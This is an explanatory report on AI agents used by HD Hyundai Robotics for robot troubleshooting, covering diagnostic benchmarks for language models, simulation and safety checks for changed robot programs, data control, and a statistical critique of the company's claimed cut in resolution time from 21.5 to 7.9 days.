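### How well they find the cause

A correct program doesn't help if it solves the wrong problem. *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (McCabe, Lukens and Huang, 2026) tested how well 12 language models could find faults in a simulated espresso machine. In each test, the machine had one of nine faults, and the model had to name it after receiving readings from eight sensors. After a wrong guess, the model could take one action, such as refilling the water tank, and read one sensor before guessing again, for up to ten rounds.

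Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest first-guess accuracy, at 61.1 percent. The three weakest models scored 13 to 15 percent, barely better than picking one of the nine faults at random. But the best models corrected wrong guesses quickly, needing fewer than two rounds on average. They easily identified a broken heating element because the boiler stayed cold. Limescale in the water circuit was harder because a model had to infer that scale increases resistance, which reduces the flow and leaves less coffee in the cup.

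If the first repair on a factory robot fails, the second may have to wait a week for the next production stop, and a wrong repair can create a new fault. An agent that narrows down the cause over several rounds is therefore most useful when it can work from existing records or from measurements that don't interrupt production.

McCabe and colleagues also put the same opening question to a model repeatedly and measured how much its answers varied. When the answers differed widely, models needed 4.85 rounds on average, about as many as guessing at random and crossing off wrong answers would take. When the answers mostly agreed, models needed 2.46 rounds. A robot maker could run its agent several times on each problem and send an engineer the cases where its diagnoses differ widely.

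Agreement doesn't prove that a diagnosis is right, however, because a model can make the same mistake every time. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 models on 6,690 multiple-choice questions about industrial equipment, mostly air-conditioning units. Each question described a condition, such as a temperature above a limit, and asked which inspection or repair made sense. The best model scored 73.6 percent, while nine practitioners averaged 45 percent in a smaller test.

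The researchers then inverted the conditions, which made the original answers wrong. The best model still chose the original answer 63 percent of the time, apparently because it matched the question to a familiar kind and gave the usual answer without working through the inverted condition. Its score also fell by 13.8 points when the researchers added more wrong answers to choose from.

An agent for robots could make the same mistake. If most of the slow robots in its records had a fixed wait that was too long, it might propose shortening the wait in the next program too, even if the timings showed that the drilling machine was late. The proposal would sound reasonable and cite real cases. The engineer could catch the mistake by comparing the time the proposal should save with the time the robot is losing. If a robot is six seconds too slow and its fixed waits add up to one second, the waits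 can't account for the whole delay.

One remedy is to make the agent show its evidence before it names a cause. In *Agentic4PDM* (Nguyen, Truong and colleagues, 2026), agents compared signals from a motor or bearing with known examples of every possible fault, noted what remained unclear and proposed further measurements. Separate control software checked that they had followed the procedure. The system did better overall than the other methods the researchers tested, including other agents. For the casting robot, a similar rule could require the agent to check signal times before it excludes the drilling machine.

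Newer models will probably do better on many of these tests, because language models have improved greatly since Llama 3.1, the 2024 model that Fares and Herbold used. But a generally stronger model isn't always better at diagnosis. In the espresso test, Claude 5 Sonnet needed 2.26 rounds on average, compared with 1.74 for the older Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Job files also don't show whether there is a rack beside the robot, so no model can detect one from the file alone.

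### What the data leave out

Repair records are often the weakest part of the data. Suppose an engineer once fixed a robot much like the one in the example and wrote only "adjusted program, robot OK". The agent's search will find this case, but the record shows only that the problem had a solution, not which lines the engineer changed or how much time that saved. If the company kept the old and new versions of the program, the agent can compare them.

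A wrong record does more harm than an empty one. An engineer may replace a cable and correct a signal number during the same visit, but report only the cable because the company has to bill the customer for it. The agent will then find a record saying that a new cable fixed the fault. After a few such records, it may recommend new cables for problems that an engineer could solve by changing one line.

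Bad records are easier to notice across many proposals than in a single one. The agent may recommend the same generic check for very different problems, or cite repair records that don't support its conclusion. If the system asks engineers why they reject these proposals, many will give similar reasons. A company can also test the agent on solved problems by hiding the repair record and checking whether the agent finds the same solution.

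The accuracy of three models also fell by 8.6 to 10.2 percent when De Silva and colleagues removed the short description of each piece of equipment from their questions. For a robot, this description would include its gripper, load and the machines around it. The service department could keep these details in the ontology, but somebody would have to update them whenever the factory changes something.

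Even good records leave out much of the physical workplace. In a factory simulated by Zhou and colleagues, a robot with a suction cup placed boxes on a pallet. Its program set the release height for boxes 100 millimetres tall. When the boxes were 200 millimetres tall, that setting put the tip of the tool 60 millimetres below the top of the box, and the box didn't come off. The program was valid and the arm could reach every position. The researchers saw the fault only when they ran the program in simulation, and they corrected it by raising the release height by 100 millimetres.

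The agent's proposal for the casting robot has a similar weakness. It counts the full 1.5 seconds of the fixed wait as saved, but the jaws take 0.4 seconds to open, which neither the program nor the robot's record mentions. The agent has found the right causes and written valid code, but with the correct time and without rounding, its three changes save 5.4 seconds. The robot would still take 40.6 seconds, narrowly missing its target. The agent also has no information about the loose air hose that the engineer discovered when the robot ran near full speed.

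### Who controls the data

A robot maker's agents handle other companies' production secrets, which appear in both repair reports and job files. Palantir says its customers control their data, and its customer here is HD Hyundai Robotics. The factory that owns the casting robot therefore needs its own agreement with HD Hyundai Robotics about who may copy and use its files.

The search for similar cases makes such an agreement more important. The three repairs that helped the agent may come from other factories, perhaps including a competitor's. An engineer at HD Hyundai Robotics may be allowed to see all of them, but the customer shouldn't learn a competitor's cycle time from the reasons in a proposal. Palantir says its software can restrict access to single rows and columns of a table. HD Hyundai Robotics could therefore give the agent the cause and solution of a repair without the customer's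 name or production figures, although stricter rules also leave the agent with fewer details to learn from.

Another concern is that the American government could gain access to the data. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets US authorities order American service providers to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. Palantir says it does not control its customers' data. That argument is strongest if the customer runs everything itself and Palantir's staff have no remote access, and weaker if the customer relies on an American cloud or lets Palantir manage the system. HD Hyundai Robotics has not said which arrangement it uses.

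If the language model runs on an outside provider's servers, the agent has to send parts of the job file and the repair records there. Palantir's *AIP security and privacy* says that these providers don't keep the data or train their models on it, and that Palantir secures technical and contractual guarantees of this. Palantir also tries to use servers in the customer's region. The document names the United States, Britain and the EU as regions where Palantir can do this for some models, but doesn't mention Korea, so a Korean customer would have to ask where its chosen model runs.

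A company can avoid sending data to a provider by running a model itself. Fares and Herbold chose Llama partly for this reason, and their version could run on a single graphics processor. HD Hyundai's shipbuilding business is already taking steps to do this. In October 2026, Palantir's head of AI architecture told 오 about visiting Busan the day before to help install models and an ontology directly on ships. The robot business could do the same, but a model it can run on its own machines may be weaker than the best ones from providers.

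HD Hyundai depends on Palantir even though it controls its own data. It could probably replace the language model without much trouble, since Palantir's software supports several. The ontology would be harder to replace because its links, actions, permissions and functions, and the agents that use them, are built for Palantir's platform. If HD Hyundai Robotics changed suppliers, it could keep its job files and repair reports, but it would have to rebuild much of the system that connects them.

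The January 2026 agreement increases this dependence by extending Foundry and AIP across the whole group. In the companies' announcement, HD Hyundai chairman Chung Kisun spoke of connecting the group's data and workflows in "a single, cohesive system". One advantage is that information about a fault in a shipyard's welding robots could help engineers who look after the same model elsewhere. But a price increase or a long outage would also affect many businesses at once.

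The companies haven't published the terms on which HD Hyundai could stop using Palantir's software. HD Hyundai Robotics can limit the risk of being locked in by regularly exporting its programs, repair records and engineers' decisions in formats that other software can read. It should also export the links between them, since without those another agent would have to work out again which robots and repairs each job file belongs to.

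## Testing a proposed change before the robot runs it

A mistake in a robot program can cost far more than the change would save, because a moving arm can damage a machine or injure somebody. HD Hyundai Robotics has not described the checks a proposal must pass, but its manuals and the international safety standard for industrial robots suggest these six, in order:

| Check | Can catch | Can miss |
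|---|---|---|
| Syntax check | Misspelled or invented commands | Valid commands that do the wrong thing |
| Simulation | Collisions with objects in the model, slow paths | Anything missing from the model |
| Engineer's review | Wrong reasons, unwanted changes | Facts the engineer doesn't know |
| Slow trial | Wrong positions and signals | Problems that appear only at speed |
| Full-speed trial | Swinging hoses, a missed time target | Rare faults |
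| Watch period | Varying parts, occasional late signals | Faults rarer than the period is long |

### Syntax and simulation

Hyundai Robotics says HRWorkbench, its PC program for the Hi6 controller, includes a syntax check. The check can catch an invented command but not a wrong input number.

Engineers can use HRSpace, the company's offline programming software, to find out where the arm will go. Hyundai Robotics' *1.1. About HRSpace3* describes a version for the older Hi5 controller. The engineer places the robot, its tool, the parts and their holders in a 3D model of the workplace, and can import their shapes from design software. HRSpace3 then runs the program on a virtual controller, which calculates the tool's path and the cycle time. It can simulate up to ten robots at once, and engineers can write scripts that imitate signals from neighbouring machines. They can also import a real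 robot's settings and job files, which is useful in a repair because the program already exists.

Hyundai Robotics claims that HRSpace3 estimates path and cycle time as precisely as a real Hi5, because its virtual controller is the same as the one in the cabinet. The claim covers the controller's calculations but not the arm, the gripper or the machines nearby. The virtual controller also lacks a few functions, such as cooperation control for robots that work together.

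HRSpace3 supports the Hi5's language, HR-BASIC, so it wouldn't suit the casting robot, whose Hi6 controller runs HRScript. HD Hyundai Robotics lists HRSpace among its software but doesn't name the controllers it supports. Another option is DELMIA, simulation software from Dassault Systèmes. DELMIA's *New Hyundai Robot Translator* announced a feature that converts simulated work into programs in Hyundai's robot language.

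### The casting robot in simulation

Suppose the engineer can simulate a Hi6 in software, using a model of the workplace from when the factory installed the line. The model still contains a parts rack that the factory removed last year, so the engineer deletes it. An object that the factory has added since would be more dangerous, because the simulated arm would pass through the space the object occupies.

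With the jaws' real opening time entered, the simulated cycle takes 40.6 seconds, which is still too long.

The simulation also shows that without points 2 and 3, the gripper passes only 2 centimetres from a measuring fixture, a stand beside the drilling machine where operators check finished castings. Point 2 had kept the arm away from the fixture as well as the rack. The engineer who solved the problem by hand deleted the same point without causing a collision, but a gap that small is hard to judge from outside the fence.

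Restoring point 2 adds 0.8 seconds, about 0.6 for the longer path and 0.2 for slowing down at the corner. The engineer finds the same amount of time to save at the conveyor. The jaws first open just wide enough to release a casting. Above the conveyor, a second signal opens them wider so that they fit over the next one, and the arm stands still for 0.8 seconds while they move. The agent did not change this pause because its other changes seemed to be enough to reach the target.

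The engineer makes the jaws spread during the journey instead, but only after the arm has passed the fixture, since wider jaws would narrow the gap again. Raising the return speed to 1,000 millimetres per second then brings the cycle time below 40 seconds. The new lines are:

```
do2=0                                # open the gripper
wait di3,5,*grip_fault               # wait up to 5 seconds for open jaws
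move L,spd=400mm/sec,accu=0,tool=1   # point 1: outside the machine
move L,spd=1000mm/sec,accu=3,tool=1  # point 2: keeps clear of the fixture
do4=1                                # spread the jaws on the way
move L,spd=1000mm/sec,accu=0,tool=1  # point 4: above the conveyor
wait di5,5,*grip_fault               # check that the jaws are fully spread
```

The last line normally adds no time, because the jaws have finished moving before the arm arrives. If the jaws stick, the line prevents the arm from coming down on a casting with them half open.

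| Version | Simulated cycle time |
|---|---|
| Agent's proposal | 40.6 s |
| With point 2 restored | 41.4 s |
| With the jaws spreading during travel | 40.6 s |
| With the return at 1,000 mm/s | 39.6 s |

### Why a real robot departs from its model

A gap of 2 centimetres in the model may be much smaller in the factory. If the robot's base is turned half a degree from its direction in the model, a gripper two metres away is out of place by

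2,000 mm × tan 0.5° ≈ 17 mm.

The real gap could then be 3 millimetres. An error in the recorded length of the gripper could use up the rest.

Engineers reduce such errors by calibration: they measure the real robot and correct the data that the controller uses. According to Hyundai Robotics' operation manual, the Hi6 has functions for calibrating the zero positions of the joints and the length of the tool. Someone still has to measure the fixture's position. On a Hi5, HRSpace3 can help by displaying the real robot's current pose in the 3D model. An engineer could move the real gripper to a corner of the fixture and check whether the model shows the gripper at the same corner.

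Cables and hoses are harder to model because they bend and swing, and their movement depends on how they are fastened. A gripper's jaws may also open more slowly when they are worn or the air pressure drops.

Late signals also lengthen the cycle. If the robot waits for ten signals in each cycle and every one arrives a tenth of a second later than in the model, the cycle takes a second longer and the casting robot misses its target again. The description of HRSpace3 does not give a measured difference between simulated and real cycle times, so engineers have to leave a margin and time the real robot.

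### The engineer's review and the danger of habit

A program can pass the simulation and still be a bad idea, so the reviewing engineer has to confirm that the rack is gone, that the gripper has the sensor listed in its record, and that the proposal addresses the customer's complaint. Because the taught points are hidden poses, the engineer also has to compare their old and new positions.

An engineer who has reviewed fifty good proposals and has ten more waiting will probably read the next one less carefully. Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions automation bias. It is a particular risk with small unrequested edits like those Fares and Herbold found, because they are easy to miss when the rest of the program is correct.

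Careless reviewing may not show up in the results for a long time. If 5 percent of proposals are wrong, the chance that ten in a row are all correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. During such a run, an engineer who approves everything unread gets the same results as a careful colleague, but faster. A company that judges its engineers by how quickly they close cases would reward the engineer who doesn't read the proposals.

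HD Hyundai Robotics has not said how often its engineers reject or change what the agents suggest. A very low rejection rate could mean either that the agents are excellent or that the engineers are not checking carefully. A company can tell which by planting mistakes in some proposals, such as a wrong input number, and counting how many the engineers find. If they miss six out of twenty, they are probably missing real mistakes as well. The system must block every planted proposal from reaching a robot, even if an engineer approves it.

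A company could also have engineers write down their own diagnosis before they see the agent's. That takes time, so it might require this only for a random sample of cases and for changes that bring the arm close to other equipment. The approval form could also include a field for a fact that the engineer has to look up, such as the smallest gap between the gripper and the nearest object. An engineer who looked up that gap for the casting robot would have found the problem with the fixture.

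### Safety rules for a changed program

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself. Part 2 covers the "robot application", which now includes the parts the robot handles and its task program (ISO, 2025). Risks vary with the programs, according to the introduction to Part 2. Anyone who changes a program should therefore check whether the existing risk assessment, the analysis of who could get hurt and how, still holds.

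A change of speed can matter because a faster arm travels farther before it stops. An arm moving at *v* metres per second and braking at *a* metres per second squared travels *v*²/2*a* metres before it stops. For the casting robot, braking at the example's 2 metres per second squared, that is 4 centimetres at the old return speed and 25 at the new one. An emergency stop brakes harder, but the distance still grows with the square of the speed. If the return is now the fastest movement near an entrance to the fenced area, the engineer has to check that the robot still stops before a person entering can reach it.

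A robot may move at no more than 250 millimetres per second when somebody works on it in manual mode at reduced speed. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of the international robotics standards committee, lists this limit as a mandatory safety function. The controller must also monitor the speed safely on all but the weakest robots, according to a product expert interviewed in KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), which appeared before the standard was final. Hyundai Robotics' *1.8.1 Main Safety Functions* gives the same limit for the Hi6 and applies it to every part of the robot, but cites the standard's 2011 edition.

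The 2025 edition also requires a way to restrict who can change the operating mode. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* describes a selector that locks in each position, such as a key switch, or another control such as access codes. A factory can use these to stop an untrained person from starting a new program in automatic mode.

The rules are less clear about who may approve the program itself. ISO's standards do not cover the duties of users, the companies that operate the robots, according to Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard*. To fill this gap, the United States added a Part 3, which sets out what users must do to keep robots safe after installation (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). The US standards body approved it on 7 October 2025, according to The Robot Report.

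Elsewhere, approval depends on national law and on what the robot maker and the factory have agreed. It would make sense for HD Hyundai Robotics' engineer to approve the program and for someone responsible at the factory to approve its use in production. The agent doesn't need the authority to give either approval. The engineer understands the program better, but the factory is more likely to know, for example, that a cleaner walks past the robot every evening.

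### Trials on the real robot

The engineer brings the simulated program to the factory during the Saturday production stop. If someone has to go inside the fence, Hyundai Robotics' *1.12 Safety Measures When Entering Inside the Safety Fence* requires two trained people. One takes the teach pendant inside so that nobody else can operate the robot, while the other supervises, ready to press the emergency stop.

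Before the first movement, the engineer checks the stop buttons and the tool data. The speed limit in manual mode depends on that data, and Hyundai Robotics warns that the tool may move too fast if its recorded length or angle is wrong. A robot with a new gripper and old settings could therefore exceed the limit during the manual trial.

The engineer uses the slow trial to check whether the arm clears the fixture and whether inputs 3 and 5 belong to the gripper. According to Hyundai Robotics, if the engineer stops the arm near the rounded corner at point 2, backs it up a little and continues, the controller may round the corner more tightly than before. The engineer should then repeat the whole movement before trusting the path.

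For the next stage, Hyundai's manual for the much older Hi4 recommends starting at 20 to 30 percent of full speed, then increasing to 50, 75 and 100 percent. The robot should complete more than one cycle at each speed, with nobody inside the fence. Before starting automatic operation, the engineer has to check that the right program and step are selected, because otherwise the robot might run the old version without the change.

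At full speed, the casting robot's loose air hose hits the door frame, as it did in the repair by hand. This time the engineer arrived with the robot's path and waits already worked out, so there is still time to clip the hose to the arm and run the trial again. The robot now takes 39.8 seconds, 0.2 more than in the simulation, because the drilling machine sends one of its signals slightly late. The customer complained on Monday and has a faster robot on Saturday, after 5 days instead of 12, because the agent and the simulation made it unnecessary to wait a week for a second production stop.

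### Watching the new program and going back

A few good cycles are weak evidence that a change won't cause rare faults. Suppose one casting in a thousand has a rough edge that catches on the jaws. If the robot handles 90 castings an hour, the chance that at least one will catch is about 51 percent in an eight-hour shift and 88 percent over three shifts. Watching the robot for several days is therefore much more useful than watching it carefully for an hour, but the case stays open longer if the company waits for the result.

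During this time, the operators need to know which alarms are new and whom to call. They also need a quick way to return to the old program. HRWorkbench can back up and restore a Hi6's files, and the controller can also make automatic backups. The engineer should save the old version separately, because a later automatic backup may contain only the new one.

Restoring the job file doesn't undo everything. If the engineer has also changed the tool data or moved a signal to another input, the old program may not work correctly until those settings are restored too. The workplace may also have changed. If a new cabinet stands where the parts rack used to be, for example, the old path over the rack may no longer be clear, and the engineer has to retest it at low speed before production restarts.

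## What the fall from 21.5 to 7.9 days shows

By HD Hyundai Robotics' figures, an average problem now takes 13.6 days less than before August. The cut is

(21.5 − 7.9) / 21.5 = 63.3 percent,

which makes the company 2.7 times as fast. Rounding hardly matters, since the exact cut must lie between 62.9 and 63.6 percent.

The fall from 21.5 to 7.9 days makes troubleshooting 2.7 times as fast, but an engineer may not solve 2.7 times as many problems, because much of the time may be waiting. The figure also compares one company before and after a change, so it measures the effect of the AI agents only if everything else stayed the same, including the kinds of problems and how the company counts them.

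### What took 21.5 days

The first newspaper account came from 신 (2026), in *HD현대로보틱스, 팔란티어 AI로 로봇 업무기간 63% 단축*, at 9:47 on a Sunday morning. Four other reporters published the same averages within about six hours. Yonhap cited a press release, which the others probably used too, so their agreement doesn't confirm the numbers independently. They did describe them differently:

| Reporter | What fell from 21.5 to 7.9 days |
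|---|---|
| Lim | The time needed to solve problems with robots |
| Ko | The time needed to complete tasks |
| 류 | The duration of work, once agents had joined the problem-solving process |
| 홍 | The work period, once the companies had put agents into problem-solving |
| 신 | The duration of work under the new way of programming robots |

Translation may explain part of the difference. The Korean phrase for "problem-solving", 문제 해결, is also the usual heading for the troubleshooting chapter of a manual. Lim chose "troubleshooting" for the headline, which suggests malfunctioning robots. 신 gives the averages directly after describing how agents and engineers improve robot programs, without mentioning faults. The 21.5 days could therefore include programming jobs in which nothing was wrong, such as commissioning, which means getting a newly installed robot to run correctly on the customer's line.

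The Korean reporters all use 기간, a word for a period of time, so the company probably measured resolution time, the calendar days from when a problem is opened to when it is closed, including waiting. Working time, the hours people spend on the problem, is usually much shorter. In the fictional example, repairing the casting robot by hand had a resolution time of 12 days, but the engineer was at the factory on only three of them.

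### What the company has not reported

The most important missing number is how many cases the averages cover. The decimals suggest someone calculated them from records, but two cases of 21 and 22 days would be enough to produce an average of 21.5. The company also hasn't said what kinds of cases they were, or how many were hardware faults, which agents can't repair.

It is also unclear which events the company counts as the start and end of a case. Suppose a customer complains on a Monday, an engineer arrives on Thursday, the robot works properly on Saturday, and the customer accepts the repair the following Friday. The case took 11 days from complaint to acceptance, 5 from complaint to working robot, and 2 from the engineer's arrival to working robot. Companies often change how they keep records when they introduce new software. If the old system recorded when the customer complained and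 the new one records when an agent receives the case, the average will fall even if customers wait just as long.

Researchers who study the delays between infection, symptoms and death have similar trouble with dates. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* lists censoring as one of three main biases in such data. Censoring means that researchers know an event happened but not exactly when. Likewise, a robot may have been too slow for weeks before anyone complained, so the date the problem began may be unknown.

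The company hasn't said which months or years the 21.5-day average covers. If it introduced the agents after an unusually bad period, for example one when engineers had left or a popular part was out of stock, the average would probably have fallen anyway. Monthly averages for the two years before August would show whether the fall had already begun.

Reopened cases can distort the average too. If an engineer closes a case after 6 days, the fault returns, and a colleague takes another 10 to fix it, the company can record one case of at least 16 days or two cases averaging 8. Rootly's *Incident response metrics*, a software vendor's guide to measuring repair times, recommends counting a reopened case once.

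Finally, other changes may have contributed to the fall. HD Hyundai and Palantir announced in January that Foundry and AIP would spread across the group. Having a robot's program, repair history and parts list in one place could save engineers days of searching, even if no language model analysed them. That would be a benefit of Palantir's software, but not of AI agents. Extra staff or a new rule for urgent cases could also have shortened the average. The season may matter too, because many Korean factories close for a summer holiday around the start of August, which gives engineers time to test robots without interrupting production.

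### Leaving out unfinished cases

A case that is still open has no final duration, so the simplest average leaves it out. This makes the average too short if the count began only recently. For example, an average calculated at the end of October includes a case opened on 21 October only if engineers solved it within ten days, while a case opened on 1 August counts even if it took almost three months.

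Statisticians call this right truncation. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* explains it with a sample of people who had all died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Anyone in the sample whose symptoms began on 31 March had died in less than five days. People who fell ill that day but died later are missing from the sample, so the disease appears to kill faster than it does.

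To see how large the effect could be for robots, suppose the agents changed nothing. One new case arrives every day, and each open case has a 4.5 percent chance of closing on any given day, however old it is. Durations then follow an exponential distribution with an average of 21.5 days. Half the cases close within 15 days, but 6 percent take more than 60.

Suppose also that the count began 75 days ago, roughly the time from the middle of August to the end of October. A case that takes *t* days is in the average only if it opened at least *t* days before the count ended. That is true of 87 percent of the ten-day cases but only 20 percent of the 60-day cases. In general, the included share is 1 − *t*/75, so the average of the closed cases is

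∫ *t* *f*(*t*) (1 − *t*/75) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) (1 − *t*/75) d*t* = 14.1 days,

where *f*(*t*) is the exponential distribution and both integrals run from 0 to 75. The average has fallen by 34 percent although engineers work exactly as fast as before. The result depends heavily on the length of the count:

| Length of the count | Share of cases closed | Average of the closed cases |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 46% | 7.9 days |
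| 75 days | 72% | 14.1 days |
| 180 days | 88% | 18.6 days |
| 365 days | 94% | 20.2 days |

By coincidence, a 30-day count gives exactly the figure that HD Hyundai Robotics announced. The count could have been that short if the agents started at the end of August and someone prepared the numbers for Ahn's speech a month later. But more than half of the new cases would still have been open, and the company would have had to overlook or ignore that.

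The distortion grows when new cases are increasing, because a larger share of all cases is recent. *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* describes the same problem early in an outbreak, when short hospital stays are over-represented in the data. HD Hyundai Robotics made far more robots in 2026 than in 2025, so it may well have had more new cases.

The distortion is smaller if durations vary less. If every case took 21.5 days, leaving out the unfinished ones wouldn't change the average. The distortion also disappears if new cases arrive at a steady rate and the company averages every case that closed since August, whenever it opened, though that average would include cases that engineers had begun without agents.

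The company could easily check for this problem, because it knows how long its open cases have been waiting. In the 75-day example, 54 cases have closed after an average of 14.1 days, and 21 are still open after an average of 19.1 days. Adding up all these days and dividing by the number of closed cases gives

(54 × 14.1 + 21 × 19.1) / 54 = 21.5 days,

the true average. This formula works only for exponential durations, but statisticians have methods for other patterns.

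Counting the open cases is an even simpler check. In the long run, their average number equals the number of new cases per day times the average resolution time. With one new case a day, a real fall from 21.5 to 7.9 days would reduce the backlog from about 22 cases to about 8. If the backlog is as large as it was in July and cases arrive at the same rate, the average resolution time can't have fallen by 63 percent.

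### Easier cases

The average also falls if engineers solve each kind of problem as slowly as before but get more of the quick ones. Suppose that easy cases take 10 days and hard cases 38.75. If 60 percent are easy, the average is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 38.75 = 21.5 days.

If the share of easy cases rises to 90 percent, it becomes

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 38.75 = 12.9 days.

That is a cut of 40 percent, although neither kind of case takes less time.

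A company could cause such a shift without meaning to mislead anyone. Managers might sensibly try the agents on simple cases first, such as slow programs, and leave broken motors to experienced engineers. The comparison is unfair if the 7.9 days cover only cases handled with agents and the 21.5 days cover all cases. Agents may also make help so easy to get that engineers record small questions they used to settle by phone.

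New products can also change the mix of cases. Herald Business reported that HD Hyundai Robotics would launch three collaborative robots, its first new ones in six years, on 1 July, apparently in 2026. Customers with a new model often have simple questions about settings, which could reduce troubleshooting time. But new models could also increase it, since engineers have no old repairs to consult when one develops a fault.

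To rule out this explanation, the company would have to publish average times for each kind of case. If cases about slow programs, for example, used to take 15 days and now take 5, a change in the mix of cases can't explain that drop. The company should sort the cases by what the customer reported, since the final diagnosis may depend on whether an AI agent took part.

### Chance and very long cases

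With few cases, an average can change a lot by luck. Suppose again that durations follow an exponential distribution. The table gives the range of true cuts that would be compatible with the measured 63 percent, using the 95 percent range that statisticians usually report:

| Cases in each period | 95 percent range for the true cut |
|---|---|
| 5 | From a 90 percent cut to a 37 percent increase |
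| 20 | 31 to 80 percent |
| 200 | 55 to 70 percent |

If the agents had no effect, a fall at least as large as the reported one would happen by chance in about one in 15 comparisons with five cases in each period, and about one in a thousand with 20 cases in each period. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the fall unless the company counted very few cases, but it could easily explain the difference between a 45 percent cut and a 63 percent cut.

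A single very long case can have the same effect. Suppose the company solved nine problems in 8 days each before August, but a tenth took 143 days because it needed a rare spare part for an old robot. The average would be 21.5 days. If ten problems after August took 7.9 days each, the average would fall by 63 percent, but the median, the middle duration when all the cases are in order, would fall only from 8 days to 7.9. Rootly recommends publishing the median next to the average, along with the duration within which 90 percent of cases close.

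Companies that run large websites know this problem well, because they have long tracked how quickly they recover from outages. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report, Davidovič used computer simulations with random draws to test whether the average recovery time can reveal an improvement after a company changes a process or buys a product. He concluded that the average is "poorly suited for decision making or trend analysis" for such outages. In the talk *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, de Vesine and Luck of the software company Datadog warned that the average produces "spurious insights and perverse incentives", especially when incidents are rare.

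Robot problems are probably more frequent than major outages, and a 63 percent fall is easier to distinguish from luck than a 10 percent one. But the warning about incentives still applies. If managers judge engineers by average troubleshooting time, engineers have a reason to close cases before they are sure the repair works.

### Waiting

Suppose that 12 of the original 21.5 days were spent waiting for production stops, spare parts or the customer's answers, leaving 9.5 days for analysis, programming and testing. If agents halved those 9.5 days, the average would fall to 16.75 days, a cut of 22 percent. Even if they eliminated them, the average would still be 12 days, so faster analysis alone could not bring it down to 7.9.

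To reach 7.9 days in this example, the company would have to cut the waiting by at least 4.1 days. Agents could help with that indirectly if production stops only once a week. An engineer who needs two more hours of testing than the stop allows loses seven days, so an agent that saves those two hours saves a week. The casting robot's repair took 5 days instead of 12 because it avoided one such wait. The reported saving of 13.6 days is close to the length of two such waits, but nobody outside the company knows whether its customers' production stops caused the delay.

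Waiting for a free engineer works differently. Suppose that a team deals with one case at a time and gets 180 new cases a year at random moments. If the time it needs for each case follows an exponential distribution, queueing theory gives the average resolution time as

365 / (cases the team can handle in a year − 180).

A team that can handle 197 cases a year takes 21.5 days on average to resolve one, because new cases spend most of that time in a queue. If the team can handle 226, the average falls to 7.9 days. The team works only 15 percent faster, which cuts the working time on each case by about 13 percent, but resolution time falls by 63 percent because cases spend much less time waiting.

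A shorter queue would benefit customers, who care about when their robots work again, but it would save the company much less labour than the headline suggests. Hiring another engineer could shorten the queue just as much. Without figures for working time, outsiders can't tell whether the agents saved a lot of labour or saved a little and happened to clear a backlog.

### Reasons to believe in a real improvement

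With a 75-day count, leaving out unfinished cases reduces the average to 14.1 days, and the shift towards easier cases reduces it to 12.9, so neither alone explains the fall to 7.9. Together they reduce it to 9.1 days, which is close, but only if the company left out many open cases and also had far fewer hard ones.

Unfinished cases also affect the average much less if engineers really have become faster, because few cases then remain open. If the 7.9 days come only from closed cases in a 75-day count, the true average is about 9.2 days, which would make the real cut 57 percent instead of 63.

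If the mix of cases changed, the agents' effect could be much weaker than the drop in the average suggests. In a hypothetical example, the share of easy cases rises from 60 to 90 percent and the company leaves out unfinished cases. The average would then fall to 7.9 days even if the agents shortened every kind of case by only 18 percent. A breakdown of cases by type is therefore one of the most useful things the company could disclose.

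The agents also have a plausible way to save time, since analysis and simulation before a visit can replace some of the repeated adjustments on site. If an engineer now needs one visit instead of three, a saving of two weeks is quite possible.

Some errors may make the improvement look smaller than it is. Engineers were still learning to use the agents during the first three months, so they may have become faster since. The company might also have sent its most difficult cases to the agents, because engineers most wanted help with those.

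HD Hyundai Robotics probably solves problems faster than it did before August, and the agents probably contributed. The agents' true effect is more likely below 63 percent than above it, because the company chose which result to announce and the most common counting mistakes exaggerate improvements.

### A test that would settle it

A fair test would compare cases with and without agents from the same months. The company could decide at random, when each case opens, whether engineers may use an agent. The two groups would then have similar robots, customers and faults on average, and any new staff or summer holidays would affect both. The company could exclude cases in which a whole production line has stopped, so that the test doesn't delay help for customers in an emergency.

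The company should keep each case in the group the computer chose, even if engineers give up on the agent and solve the case by hand. Otherwise the agent group's results would leave out hard cases and make the agents look more effective than they are.

Even with random assignment, a comparison can understate how useful the agents are if the same engineers handle cases with and without them. An engineer may learn from an agent that fixed waits often slow a robot down, then use this knowledge in a case without an agent. Engineers may also use the time agents save them to finish the other cases sooner.

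Introducing the agents in stages avoids much of this. The company could draw lots for the order in which its service teams get them, start one team each month, and compare teams that have the agents with teams still waiting. This method would need more cases, because a team's cases resemble one another, and it would have to allow for changes from month to month. If every team already has the agents, the company could use the method for the next major version or for new sales offices abroad.

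HD Hyundai Robotics has made tens of thousands of robots, so it should have enough cases for a randomized test. If individual cases were randomly assigned and their durations were exponentially distributed, about 42 closed cases in total would give a 90 percent chance of detecting a true cut of 63 percent. Detecting a 30 percent cut would require about 330 cases.

Before the test begins, the company should write down which cases to include and when timing starts and stops. For customers, the most useful measure is the time from their first report until they accept the repair. Every case must stay in the results, including those still open when the test ends. For example, the company could follow each case for 90 days and report the share still unsolved after 7, 14, 30 and 90 days. It can also calculate a median from this data if at least half of the cases have closed.

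Engineers should also record their working time, including time spent checking and correcting the agents' proposals. The total should include the hours other employees spend maintaining the ontology and cleaning up repair records, because the old method didn't require that work. If resolution time falls by 60 percent but working time by only 10 percent, the agents are mainly reducing waiting, and the company shouldn't expect to save much labour.

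Finally, the company should count how many faults return within 30 days of a case closing. If the agent group's cases close after 7.9 days on average, but one in five comes back and takes another 20 days to solve, customers go without a properly working robot for an average of 7.9 + 0.2 × 20 = 11.9 days. Someone who doesn't know which cases involved an agent should decide whether a new complaint concerns the same fault, since an engineer who wants the agents to succeed could easily record it as a new problem.

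## How the result compares with other tests of AI at work

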